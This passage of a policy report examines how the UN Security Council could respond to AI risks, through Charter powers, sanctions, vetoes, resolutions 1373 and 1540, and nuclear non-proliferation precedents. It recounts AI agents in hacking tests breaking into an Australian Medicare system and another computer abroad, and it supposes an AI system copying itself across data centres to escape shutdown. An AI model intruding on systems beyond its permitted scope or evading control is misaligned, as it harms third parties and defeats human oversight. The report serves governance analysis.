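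People who want the Council to act now worry less about the damage so far than about what more capable agents might do. The Charter allows for prevention, since Article 1 includes the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace" among the UN's purposes. The Council also called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat without waiting for terrorists to use them. But de Souza Dias takes "threat" to imply imminent danger. Bengio told the Council that the dangers of AI are "real and imminent", while Delangue warned it against fear-based narratives. Article 39 sets no standard of proof, so the Council could lawfully rely on Bengio's view if enough members found it convincing. Security Council Report points out that the risks may have become harder to contain if the Council waits until nobody disagrees.

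### What the Council could order, and whom it could reach

Article 40 lets the Council call for provisional measures while it decides what else to do. These do not affect anyone's rights or claims, so they would suit an incident whose facts are still unclear. For example, the Council might call on the United States to make sure that OpenAI keeps its agents' logs and stops testing their hacking skills on computers with a route to the internet. If the parties ignored the call, the Council would have to take that into account later.

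Article 41 covers measures short of force. Its examples include cutting economic relations and interrupting "rail, sea, air, postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". According to Security Council Report, lawyers have cited the last four words to support measures against digital networks. The Council can also take measures that Article 41 doesn't list, and it relied on the article to set up criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

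| Possible measure | Charter article | Who would carry it out | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate the Medicare intrusion | 34 | Investigators appointed by the Council | They would need the company or its government to open the records |
| Call for OpenAI to keep its logs and pause risky tests | 40 | The US government, through the company | A call may not create a legal duty |
| Order states to make developers report intrusions abroad | 41 | Each government, through national law | Whether the Council should write general rules |
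| Freeze the assets of a named developer | 41 | Governments and banks | Whether the penalty fits the harm, and how the company could contest it |
| Cut off a developer's chips or network access | 41 | States with control over suppliers and networks | Whether the danger is serious enough |
| Shut down a data centre by force | 42 | States willing to take part | Whether milder measures would fail |

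Most of these measures place duties on governments. De Souza Dias suggests that the Council could also address technology companies directly, for example by requiring cryptocurrency exchanges to check transactions against sanctions lists. The Council has made demands of armed groups and individuals before, and some lawyers think such demands bind them. But it cannot fine a company or seize its servers, so a government would still have to enforce its demands.

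A 1945 US law allows the president to carry out Article 41 measures by restricting economic relations and communications. Private citizens would have trouble enforcing a Council resolution in American courts without further legislation, and a federal appeals court rejected such an attempt in 1976.

If the Council or its sanctions committee named a company for an asset freeze, every UN member would have to freeze any of the company's assets within its jurisdiction. OpenAI has customers around the world, so a freeze could hurt it even if the US government were slow to cooperate. A freeze would also be far out of proportion to the loss of some health statistics.

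Article 25 obliges member states to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives their Charter obligations priority over those in "any other international agreement". If the Council ordered governments to stop supplying chips to a developer, they could not cite a trade agreement that required them to keep the market open as grounds for refusing. Article 103 does not mention national constitutions, however, and governments could still face challenges in their own courts.

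The Charter gives some support to the argument Kratsios made to the Council, that nations should regulate AI for themselves. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". A licensing system for American laboratories might be a domestic matter, though the intrusion into an Australian government website was hardly a domestic American one. But the same paragraph exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. If the Council found a threat to the peace and imposed measures, the United States could not lawfully ignore them by calling AI a domestic matter, so it would have to veto the resolution to stop them.

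Article 42 lets the Council authorise force if it considers that measures under Article 41 would be inadequate or have proved inadequate. The text mentions "air, sea, or land forces", but some lawyers argue that, given its purpose, it also allows cyber operations. The Council could conceivably consider such action if an AI system were copying itself across data centres in a country whose government refused to shut them down. Nothing that happened in 2026 came close to that.

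### The veto and the other limits

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the United States, and the developers of the strongest openly shared models are in China. Either country could veto sanctions on its own companies. The Council has imposed sanctions on Iraq, North Korea and Iran, none of which has a veto. It could more easily act against a dangerous AI developer in a country like these than against an American or Chinese company that posed a greater risk. Many governments would reasonably see this as unfair.

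The Council also knows little about AI companies beyond what governments and the companies tell it. *The Security Council as World Legislator*, Chesterman's account of a 2004 discussion among international lawyers, notes that the Council has few staff of its own and depends almost entirely on member states for information. After the October 2024 statement on scientific developments, some members tried and failed to get regular analysis from the Secretary-General. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," Kratsios told the Council, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

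The Council could hire people who understand the technology. Article 29 lets it create the bodies it needs, and in the 1990s it sent its own weapons inspectors to Iraq. Inspectors of an AI company would need its logs, its test results and perhaps access to its models. Even expert inspectors could not get these without the cooperation of the company or its government.

The Council's powers also have legal limits. Article 24 requires it to follow the UN's purposes and principles, which include respect for human rights. At the 2004 discussion, the Egyptian jurist Georges Abi-Saab said the Council can impose a ceasefire line in response to a specific threat but cannot make that line the legal border between two states that disagree about where the border is. By the same reasoning, the Council would have a stronger legal basis for ordering a temporary halt to tests that had caused break-ins than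 for designing a permanent licensing system for AI.

No court has general authority to strike down a Council resolution, but judges have occasionally examined one when a case depended on it. In *Tadić* (1995), a Bosnian Serb defendant argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal trying him. The tribunal's appeal judges decided they could consider the argument, then rejected it.

In the *Lockerbie* case (1992), Libya asked the International Court of Justice to stop Britain and the United States from pressuring it to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner. The court refused because a Council resolution requiring Libya to cooperate took priority under Article 103. The parties dropped the case before the court could rule on whether the resolution was lawful.

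In *Kadi* (2008), the European Union's highest court annulled the EU measure that froze a Saudi businessman's assets on the Security Council's instructions, because he had no fair chance to answer the evidence against him. The court reviewed only the EU's own law, not the Council's resolution. An AI company under sanctions could bring a similar challenge wherever independent courts can review how the government applies them. If it won in Europe, European governments would have to choose between obeying their court and the Council.

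### Ways round a veto

In 1950, the General Assembly adopted a resolution, Uniting for Peace, that partly works around the veto. If disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from dealing with an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly can take up the matter and recommend collective measures. It can meet in emergency session at the request of any nine Council members or a majority of UN members. The Council's vote to call a session is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

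The Security Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly in February 2022, after Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The session went ahead although Russia voted against it. 141 countries then demanded that Russia withdraw its forces, but Russia did not comply.

If the United States vetoed a resolution on OpenAI, the Assembly could therefore recommend that governments stop buying the company's products until it gave them its records. Each government would be free to ignore the recommendation, although some might welcome it as a public justification for acting. Article 18 requires recommendations on peace and security to win two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. Russia's AI draft in November, which needed only a simple majority, got 58% of those votes, so an AI text with majority support could still fall short of two-thirds.

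The Assembly added another procedure in April 2022, on an initiative led by Liechtenstein. The Assembly's president must now convene a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto. The country that cast the veto can explain itself and other countries can criticise it in public, but the debate cannot overturn the veto. The rule also doesn't cover resolutions that diplomats abandon because they expect a veto, and any attempt to sanction an American AI company would probably be abandoned for that reason.

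The Assembly could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion under Article 96, and no country could veto the request. De Souza Dias thinks the court could usefully clarify how international law applies to digital technology. For example, the Assembly might ask what a government must do to stop companies' AI agents from breaking into computers abroad. The opinion would not be binding, but Australia could use it in a later dispute. Requesting an opinion may be a better use of the Assembly than holding an emergency session over an intrusion that caused little harm.

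### Political will or the wrong design?

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026) identifies five gaps in the Council's ability to deal with AI. The Council has no organised access to technical experts, and it does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. It has trouble establishing, through its existing mechanisms, who is responsible for risks that AI creates. It has not worked out how AI affects its decisions under Article 39 about what counts as a threat to the peace. It has also fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation, peacekeeping and monitoring sanctions.

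The paper offers two explanations. First, governments designed the Council to deal with conduct attributable to identifiable actors, while AI involves private companies and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe. Second, the Council has most of the machinery it needs but lacks "the political will to retool it".

The Council's history suggests that its design is not the main problem, because it has adapted to terrorist networks, pirates and an epidemic. Australia also had little difficulty identifying who was responsible for the Medicare intrusion, since OpenAI told it. The design could become a serious problem if an agent ran on rented servers in several countries and no developer admitted building it. Security Council Report notes that UN advisers have warned of systems that nobody could meaningfully attribute to a person, a company or a state. The Council could still declare such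 a system a threat to the peace, but it would not know whose assets to freeze.

Political will is a better explanation, but it needs to be more specific. No permanent member had an interest in blocking action against piracy or Ebola. But the United States wants to protect its AI companies from international regulation, and all five permanent members are investing heavily in military AI, according to an analysis from the Geneva Graduate Institute. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) describes a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. The two governments with the most control over the leading companies can also block the Council from acting against them. Better expertise and a clear definition of an AI threat would not change that.

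The NYU Center on International Cooperation and Security Council Report therefore both recommend changes that need less agreement. Security Council Report proposes an informal group of experts on technology and security, and wants the UN Secretariat to keep a record of the language on technology that the Council has already agreed. It also wants members to use existing working methods to raise serious cyber incidents when a formal discussion is politically difficult. Nearly two-thirds of the Council's 23 meetings specifically on technology between 2016 and 2025 were informal ones, known as Arria-formula meetings. The NYU Center recommends regular briefings on AI, more use of the Council's existing experts to monitor violations involving technology, and a clearer account of how Article 39 applies.

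The last of these could make the most difference. If the Council said in advance that it would treat an AI agent's attack on a hospital system or a power grid as a threat to the peace, governments and companies would know better what to prevent and report. But any permanent member could veto a resolution saying so, and all fifteen members would have to agree to a presidential statement. The centre expects the least resistance to using AI in the Council's own peace work, which would not help a country in Australia's position.

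The centre also thinks the Council's debates can help create customary international law, the unwritten rules that develop when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. This can happen, but slowly. A state that consistently objects while a rule is forming can generally avoid being bound by it, and the United States is already objecting to global rules on AI.

Australia mainly needed an earlier warning, and the UN already has a tool outside the Council that could help. By January 2026, 121 governments had nominated officials for a UN directory of contacts for cyber incidents. American officials could use it to quickly find the right person to warn in another government. But they would first have to know about the intrusion, and no international rule required OpenAI to tell them.

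## Council resolutions that bind every state, and whether one could cover AI

In theory, the Security Council could itself bind every state to rules on AI. In 2001 it ordered all governments to pass laws against the financing of terrorism, and in 2004 it did the same to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. Lawyers call these legislative resolutions because they place general duties on all states with no end date, whereas an ordinary Council order deals with one crisis and lapses when it ends. The 2004 text, resolution 1540, is the closest the Council has come to making a rule on a technology.

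### Resolution 1373 and terrorist money

The Council adopted resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It requires every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money and refuse them shelter. A 1999 treaty on terrorist financing had not yet come into force because too few states had ratified it. The resolution made parts of that treaty compulsory for every state, including those that had never signed it.

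Resolution 1373 also went further than the treaty, as the international lawyer Hinojosa Martínez shows. The treaty requires states to seize money that people have used or set aside for terrorist crimes. The resolution requires them to freeze all the funds of the people involved, of the businesses they control and of "associated persons and entities". It also forbids anyone in the country to provide them with financial services, whereas the treaty mostly calls for uninvolved banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The duties to prosecute terrorists and deny them shelter were less new, because the General Assembly had already described most of these duties as existing law.

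Governments report their actions to a committee of all fifteen Council members. The resolution sets no penalty for governments that do nothing, but most cooperated. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who chaired the committee, told the Council in 2001 that governments had brought questions about the substance to its meetings, when they might well have brought complaints about the Council. *The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon 2005) quotes him and a Costa Rican diplomat, who observed that for the first time in history the Council had "enacted legislation for the rest of the international community."

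### Resolution 1540 and its record

The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons mainly restrict what governments themselves may do. In February 2004 the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad, which showed how much a private network could spread. That April the Council's president told reporters that there was a "gap in international law pertaining to non-State actors" and that the threat could not wait for a new treaty. The Council unanimously passed resolution 1540 later that month.

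The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires three things of states concerning nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They must give no support to non-state actors who try to obtain these weapons. They must adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors who make, acquire or use them, or who help others to do so. They must also control the relevant materials through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export licences. A non-state actor is any person or entity acting without a state's lawful authority, so a company can be one.

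These duties are binding because the Council cited Chapter VII and wrote "decides" in front of each. But the resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective", so while a state that has passed no law is plainly in breach, it is much harder to say whether a weak law is enough.

A committee of all the Council's members receives the reports. The Council created it for two years and has kept renewing it. The latest renewal, in November 2022, runs until 30 November 2032. As with resolution 1373, a breach carries no automatic penalty. The Council said only that it would watch progress closely and take "further decisions which may be required". Punishing a government that ignored the resolution would therefore take a second resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

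By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The other eight had missed the Council's six-month deadline by more than twenty-one years. The 1540 Committee (2025) had written to all eight in June 2024 to encourage them to report. Altogether, 157 states have named an official as a contact point. According to a UN summary of an August 2025 briefing, 48 states had presented national action plans, and 24 had submitted 33 requests for help between them.

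It is harder to tell whether states have adopted the right measures than whether they have submitted reports. In its 2016 review the committee counted 64,076 possible measures across the UN's membership, or 332 for each state. Many governments are far from adopting them all. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that only six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have enacted national export control legislation. Liberia last submitted a national report in 2013. Because the resolution provides for no inspectors, the committee can learn from a report that a country has a law on dangerous pathogens, but has to take the government's word for whether it is enforced at the border.

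Every Council member supports the purpose of this system, but the committee has had trouble functioning. In 2025 its members rejected six successive drafts of its annual work programme. The British official who coordinated the 2026 programme told UNODA that it passed at the first attempt partly because the draft deliberately avoided contentious subjects. In March 2026 the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts. The experts' proposals go ahead only if no committee member objects, and the United States and Russia disagree about how much freedom the experts should have. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

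### Whether the Council may legislate

The Charter does not expressly give the Council power to make general laws, but does not forbid it either. Matthew Happold, a British international lawyer, argued in 2003 that resolution 1373 exceeded the Council's powers because Chapter VII exists to deal with specific situations. In his view, the Council could order a government to stop sheltering a particular armed group, but could not respond to the general danger of terrorism by ordering all governments to rewrite their criminal law. Gerald Fitzmaurice, a judge at the International Court of Justice, made a similar point in 1971, writing that states set up the Council "to keep the peace, not to change the world order".

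Joyner (2007), in *Non-proliferation Law and the United Nations System*, argues more specifically that by adopting resolution 1540 under Chapter VII, the Council took for itself a role that the Charter requires it to share. Under Article 26, the Council must draw up plans for regulating armaments and submit them to the UN's members, who decide whether to accept them. Article 11 also gives the General Assembly a role. Happold uses Article 26 against Council legislation in general. He sees no reason to think the Council can impose general duties in other areas if it cannot do so even on armaments, where the Charter gives it a specific task.

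In 1951 the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen suggested that the Council could get round Article 26 by declaring that ignoring its plan for regulating armaments was a threat to the peace, and then enforcing the plan under Chapter VII. Hinojosa Martínez accepts this for a state whose weapons really endanger others, but not as a way to impose a general disarmament scheme on governments that reject it. He also thinks Happold reads too much into Article 26, which deals only with armaments.

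A rule against using AI to make biological weapons looks like arms regulation, so Joyner's objection would apply to it as it does to resolution 1540. A general licensing rule for frontier models might fall outside Article 26 altogether, because a model that writes software and answers medical questions is hardly an armament. But such a rule would be more exposed to Happold's argument, because its supporters would have to show that training large models, wherever it takes place, is a threat to the peace.

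The practical case for Council legislation is that it is fast and binds every state. A treaty takes years to negotiate and binds only the states that join, so terrorists can operate from a state that has not joined. If the Council may order one country to strengthen dangerously weak laws, it seems odd that it could not order every country to do the same when the danger is global. South Korea, which had no seat on the Council at the time, said in the 2004 debate that the urgency made it "fitting and timely" for the Council to act.

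Marschik (2005), a working paper on the Council as a legislator, finds that resolution 1540 provoked much stronger reactions than resolution 1373 had. India refused to accept obligations from treaties it had not signed, and the United States assured states that they would not have to join any. Nepal called the Council's decision-making opaque and exclusive. Egypt wanted any Council rule to last only until states could conclude a treaty. Even China's ambassador, who voted for resolution 1540, said he would prefer a treaty in the longer run, but no treaty has replaced the resolution.

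Hinojosa Martínez concludes from the debate that most states accepted Council legislation in exceptional and urgent cases. Talmon also accepts that the Council can legislate, but only to serve international peace and security and only as the Charter allows. The 185 reports are weaker evidence of consent than they look, because a government can agree that terrorists should not have nerve gas without agreeing that the Council's fifteen members may make law for all 193 UN states.

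Wang (2025), in *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council*, rejects the idea that these cases gave the Council a legislative power. He argues that the resolutions misused the Council's powers but did not exceed them, so states must still obey. He also thinks the Council learned from the reaction to resolution 1540 and has largely held back over the past decade. The exceptions concern terrorism. In 2014 the Council ordered all states to make it a crime to travel abroad to join a terrorist group, and in 2017 it ordered them to collect airline passenger data and build biometric identification systems. The 2017 order shows that the Council can still dictate how every government uses a technology when its members have a common enemy.

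No court is likely to settle the argument. *Security Council Legislation, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter* (2011) argues that law alone cannot stop the Council's powers from growing, because there are no enforceable criteria and no court that states must use. It instead proposes a subsidiarity test, under which the Council should make a rule only if it is better placed to do so than national governments. A rule on biological weapons passes easily, since one careless country can endanger all the others. It is less clear whether a rule on AI licensing would pass, because only a few countries now have companies that can train frontier models, and those countries could license them without the Council. A global rule would mainly stop developers from moving to a country without licensing.

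### How far resolution 1540 already covers AI

In 2023 the UAE Mission to the UN told the Council that the risk of non-state actors using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction made the Resolution 1540 system more important. AI now comes up regularly at meetings on the resolution, and UNODA has proposed an AI tool to help customs and licensing officials recognise controlled goods.

Much of the resolution applies regardless of the tools people use. Every state must already make it a crime for a non-state actor to develop a biological weapon, whether with help from a chatbot or a textbook. States must also punish those who assist, which would include a developer that knowingly helped a terrorist. The resolution is unclear about cases where a model answers a stranger's question without anyone at the company knowing, and a prosecutor would usually have to prove knowledge or intent.

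The export controls could reach some AI systems as well. The resolution requires controls over "related materials", which include technology that "could be used" to design or produce these weapons, provided that a treaty, an international arrangement or a national control list covers it. This includes some dual-use technology, meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, although Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, thinks the resolution seems to leave such technology out and wants the Council to broaden it. A government that put a toxin-design model on its control list would bring the model within the resolution. But the Council only "calls upon" states to develop such lists, so a model on no list stays outside.

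The resolution also covers unmanned systems "specially designed" to deliver the weapons. That would include an autonomous drone built to spray a pathogen, but not a general-purpose model used to fly one. In *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, Nicolini is more concerned about AI-enabled weapons such as the drones used in Libya, which armed groups can obtain far more easily than a nuclear device. AI-enabled weapons with conventional explosives clearly fall outside the resolution. She suggests amending it or adopting a new one on emerging technologies.

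The biggest gap is earlier in the process, where the resolution doesn't require a developer to find out whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, or to add safeguards if it could.

### A narrow AI resolution

Suppose the United Kingdom, which has been vice-chair of the 1540 committee since 2011, decided to fill that gap. Amodei's suggestion to the Council of a ban on AI-made biological weapons would give it a starting point. A draft on the model of resolution 1540 might run as follows:

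1. The Council determines that the use of AI by non-state actors to make biological weapons is a threat to international peace and security.
2. All states shall make it a crime to use an AI system for this purpose, or to supply one knowing that someone will.
3. All states shall require developers to test their most capable models for this danger before releasing them, and to keep effective safeguards on any model that poses it.
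4. All states shall report to the 1540 committee within six months.
5. Nothing in the resolution changes states' rights and duties under the Biological Weapons Convention.

Paragraph 2 would be easy to negotiate because it mostly repeats what states must already do. Paragraph 3 is new and would be hard to negotiate. China promotes openly shared models, whose safeguards can be removed by anyone who downloads them, and the United States would not want the Council to write rules for American laboratories. The obvious compromise is to change "shall require" to "calls upon states to encourage", which would make the only important paragraph non-binding.

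If the draft reached a vote, it would need nine votes in favour and no veto. Each government would then have to change its own law. In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass a statute before officials could compel every developer to run the tests. Liberia has no frontier developer, so it could comply with paragraph 3 by passing a short law that applied to nobody, though it might need help with the criminal offence in paragraph 2.

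Six months later, states would submit their reports. The US report would name the statute, the agency in charge and the penalties, and the committee's experts would compare it with a checklist. They would have no right to see the test results. If a company skipped the tests, a US agency or court would have to deal with it. If the United States passed no law, the committee could write letters and offer advice, and the Council could take "further decisions", which the United States could veto.

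OpenAI's agents would have broken no part of this resolution, because biological weapons did not come into either break-in.

### A broad AI resolution

A broader draft would deal with loss of control as well as misuse. It might order all states to forbid developers to train any model using more than a set amount of compute (the specialised chips and processing that AI needs) without a licence. Governments could grant a licence only if the developer showed that it could keep the system under control, and would have to withdraw it after a serious breach. Bengio recommended licensing to the Council in September, but did not ask the Council to impose it.

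This version could have covered the Medicare intrusion, because a licence can apply from the start of training, before a company releases anything. The licence could have required the company to keep test agents off the open internet and meet the 72-hour deadline for reporting intrusions.

Enforcement would still have depended on the United States. If American officials had issued the licence and never checked whether its conditions were met, Australia could have complained to the committee and cited a binding rule. But a committee that worked like the 1540 committee could not have criticised the United States without American consent.

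| | Narrow draft | Broad draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty on states | Criminalise non-state use of AI for biological weapons and make developers guard against it | License the training of the largest models |
| Already in resolution 1540? | Most of the crime, but not the testing | Almost none of it |
| Main legal objection | It bypasses Article 26 | It answers no specific threat to the peace |
| Who would have to change most? | Countries with leading developers, if the testing duty stayed in | The United States and China |
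| Would it have covered the Medicare intrusion? | No | Yes, through the licence conditions |

### Why the permanent members might accept one and not the other

Resolution 1540 may have succeeded because it required little new of the permanent members. They already had laws and export controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the resolution did not restrict their own arsenals because it dealt with non-state actors. A frontier AI rule, by contrast, would first constrain two of the permanent members, the United States and China.

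*Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the text shrank from a broader initiative against proliferation into a code of conduct that the five permanent members could agree on. Wang notes that in the open debate, the United States, Russia, France and China largely ignored the question of whether the Council had a mandate to legislate. The United Kingdom denied that the Council was legislating at all. Much of the criticism came from countries that would have to write new laws without having had a vote on the resolution.

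A better test came in April 2024, when the Council voted on a rule that would have restrained a permanent member. The United States and Japan proposed a resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, after Washington had accused Russia of developing one. Thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed its own resolution against weapons of any kind in space, which failed to win the nine votes it needed. The resolution Russia vetoed mostly restated a ban in the Outer Space Treaty, which Russia had accepted decades earlier. Even a rule that a permanent member has already accepted can therefore fail if it is clearly aimed at that member.

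Votes on AI support the same conclusion. In late 2025 the United States and Russia opposed resolutions on military AI in a General Assembly committee, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. One of these, a non-binding resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, passed by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions.

Resolution 1373 placed real duties on the permanent members' own banks and police. The permanent members accepted these duties because they feared the same terrorists, and because the United States, which had just been attacked, wanted other countries to adopt measures that it was taking anyway. So a powerful state may accept a burdensome rule if it already follows the rule at home and wants its rivals to follow it too. If Congress required licences to train frontier AI models, American companies would have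 a strong reason to want Chinese companies to face the same requirement, and Washington might find a binding Council resolution more attractive than it does now.

Even if the explanation is right, the narrow draft might not pass. Russia has few frontier developers to protect, but it objects to the Council as a forum for AI and might veto the draft for that reason. The draft's testing duty would also burden the United States and China, and without that duty the draft would add very little to resolution 1540.

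A third draft containing only the 72-hour notice rule would suit Australia better than either of the others. The rule is far less demanding than licensing, but the United States has not agreed to let the Council order such notices, and the Medicare intrusion alone would hardly justify using Chapter VII.

For the next year or so, AI is more likely to enter the 1540 system through guidance than through a new resolution. The committee has to finish a full review of the resolution by December 2027. It recently published its first voluntary technical reference guide, on export controls, and could write another on AI models that help design pathogens if none of its fifteen members objected. It has a reason to do so because the Council's 2022 renewal noted the risk that non-state actors will exploit rapid advances in science. The committee could use the guide to recommend which models governments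 should put on their control lists, and listed models would then come under existing binding duties.

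## What happened when nuclear violations reached the Security Council

Unlike the 1540 committee, the older rules against the spread of nuclear weapons provide for inspectors, and they set out how an inspector's findings can reach the Security Council. This makes them the precedent people cite most often for AI, as Barrot did at the Council's September briefing. Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons today than people feared in the 1960s, but the Council's contribution to that is modest, and it can no longer properly monitor some of the sanctions it has imposed.

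### The Baruch Plan

American officials tried to deal with the veto within a year of Hiroshima. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the financier representing the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, including uranium mines and enrichment plants. Most of the plan came from a report that Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency, had overseen that spring. The report argued that inspectors could not keep up with plants that governments ran themselves, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, finding one run by anyone else would be enough to establish a violation.

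Baruch added penalties for states that broke the rules, and no permanent member could have vetoed a penalty. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he told the commission. The veto would have remained for everything else.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American. Controls would come later, and the veto would stay. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. The commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution endorsing the commission's work, and in August 1949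 it tested its first bomb.

The veto was probably not the main reason the plan failed, since neither government trusted the other enough to go first. Acheson thought the clause on punishment added little. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules were. Likewise, without a veto, the Council could lawfully order the United States to close an AI laboratory, but nobody could make it obey.

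### The treaty's bargain and the route to the Council

The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, dropped international ownership and let governments run their own nuclear industries. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 could keep their weapons, and all others had to promise never to acquire any. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The five countries that could keep their weapons are also the five permanent members of the Security Council.

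The treaty now has 191 parties, according to AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). A state may leave on three months' notice, but it must tell the Council which "extraordinary events" led it to leave.

The NPT contains no penalties. It requires every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspection and accounting. Each government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check its accounts against their own measurements. They use seals and cameras to check that nothing disappears between visits. The agency judges missing material against the amount roughly needed for a bomb, which it sets at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or eight kilograms of plutonium.

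If material is missing or a government refuses access, Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out the next steps:

1. The inspectors report to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 countries.
2. The Board decides whether the state has broken its agreement and calls on it to put things right.
3. The Board reports the breach to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also withdraw the agency's technical help and suspend the state's rights as a member.
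4. The Security Council decides what to do, if anything.

No country can veto a decision of the IAEA's Board of Governors. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, although China and Russia voted against it. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because both countries have a veto there.

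The Board had previously reported Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria to the Council. Romania and Libya had admitted past breaches, and the Board reported their cases only for information. In 2011 it reported Syria over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia and China opposed that referral too, and the Council took no action.

### Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT early, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. Iraq was also secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at a site they visited. The outside world learned how far Iraq had got only after an American-led coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in February 1991.

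In April 1991 the Council adopted resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any material it could use for a nuclear weapon. A new UN commission and the IAEA could inspect sites whether or not Iraq had declared them. The near-total trade ban that the Council had imposed after the invasion of Kuwait would continue until Iraq complied. In July the IAEA's Board found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

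Iraq resisted the inspections throughout. In September 1991 its troops held inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the bomb programme. The inspectors left with the documents. By 1998 the IAEA had destroyed or removed everything it knew of that Iraq could use to make nuclear weapons, and the trade ban had impoverished ordinary Iraqis. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them, and did not return for four years.

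In November 2002 the Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply, in resolution 1441. Inspectors went back, and on 7 March 2003 IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei told the Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a further resolution to clear the way for war. France threatened to veto it, and the sponsors also lacked the nine votes needed to pass it, so they withdrew the draft. The invasion began on 20 March. The United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breaches had revived the Council's 1990 authorisation of force, a theory that most other governments rejected. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

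Inspection worked in Iraq, but only because Iraq had lost a war and the permanent members had largely agreed on what to demand. The Council could not stop two permanent members from going to war after inspectors had found no nuclear programme.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in seven years later. The inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When the IAEA asked to see two waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to reconsider its withdrawal, with China abstaining. North Korea then suspended the withdrawal, and a deal with the United States in 1994 froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel and the promise of new reactors.

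That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 again declared it was leaving the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Council a second time, but the Council adopted no resolution until July 2006, when it condemned North Korean missile launches. North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October, and five days later the Council unanimously imposed sanctions under Chapter VII in resolution 1718. By the end of 2017 the Council had tightened the sanctions repeatedly, banning coal exports and limiting oil imports. The permanent members agreed every time, yet North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests by then and now probably has dozens of warheads.

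Sanctions could not end North Korea's nuclear programme the way inspections had ended Iraq's after its defeat in the Gulf War. China, which handles most of North Korea's trade, did not want its neighbour to collapse. The Council also imposed its first sanctions only when North Korea already had a bomb.

The permanent members' agreement broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In May that year, Russia and China vetoed new sanctions over North Korea's missile launches. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had monitored the sanctions since 2009. Russia had a direct interest in ending the panel's work. According to *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026), the panel's last report confirmed several cases in which Russia and North Korea had broken the sanctions together.

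The sanctions are still legally in force because they have no end date. To lift them, Russia would need a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. But the panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, so a single veto was enough to end it. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, but it does not report on behalf of the Council.

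### Iran and the snapback clause

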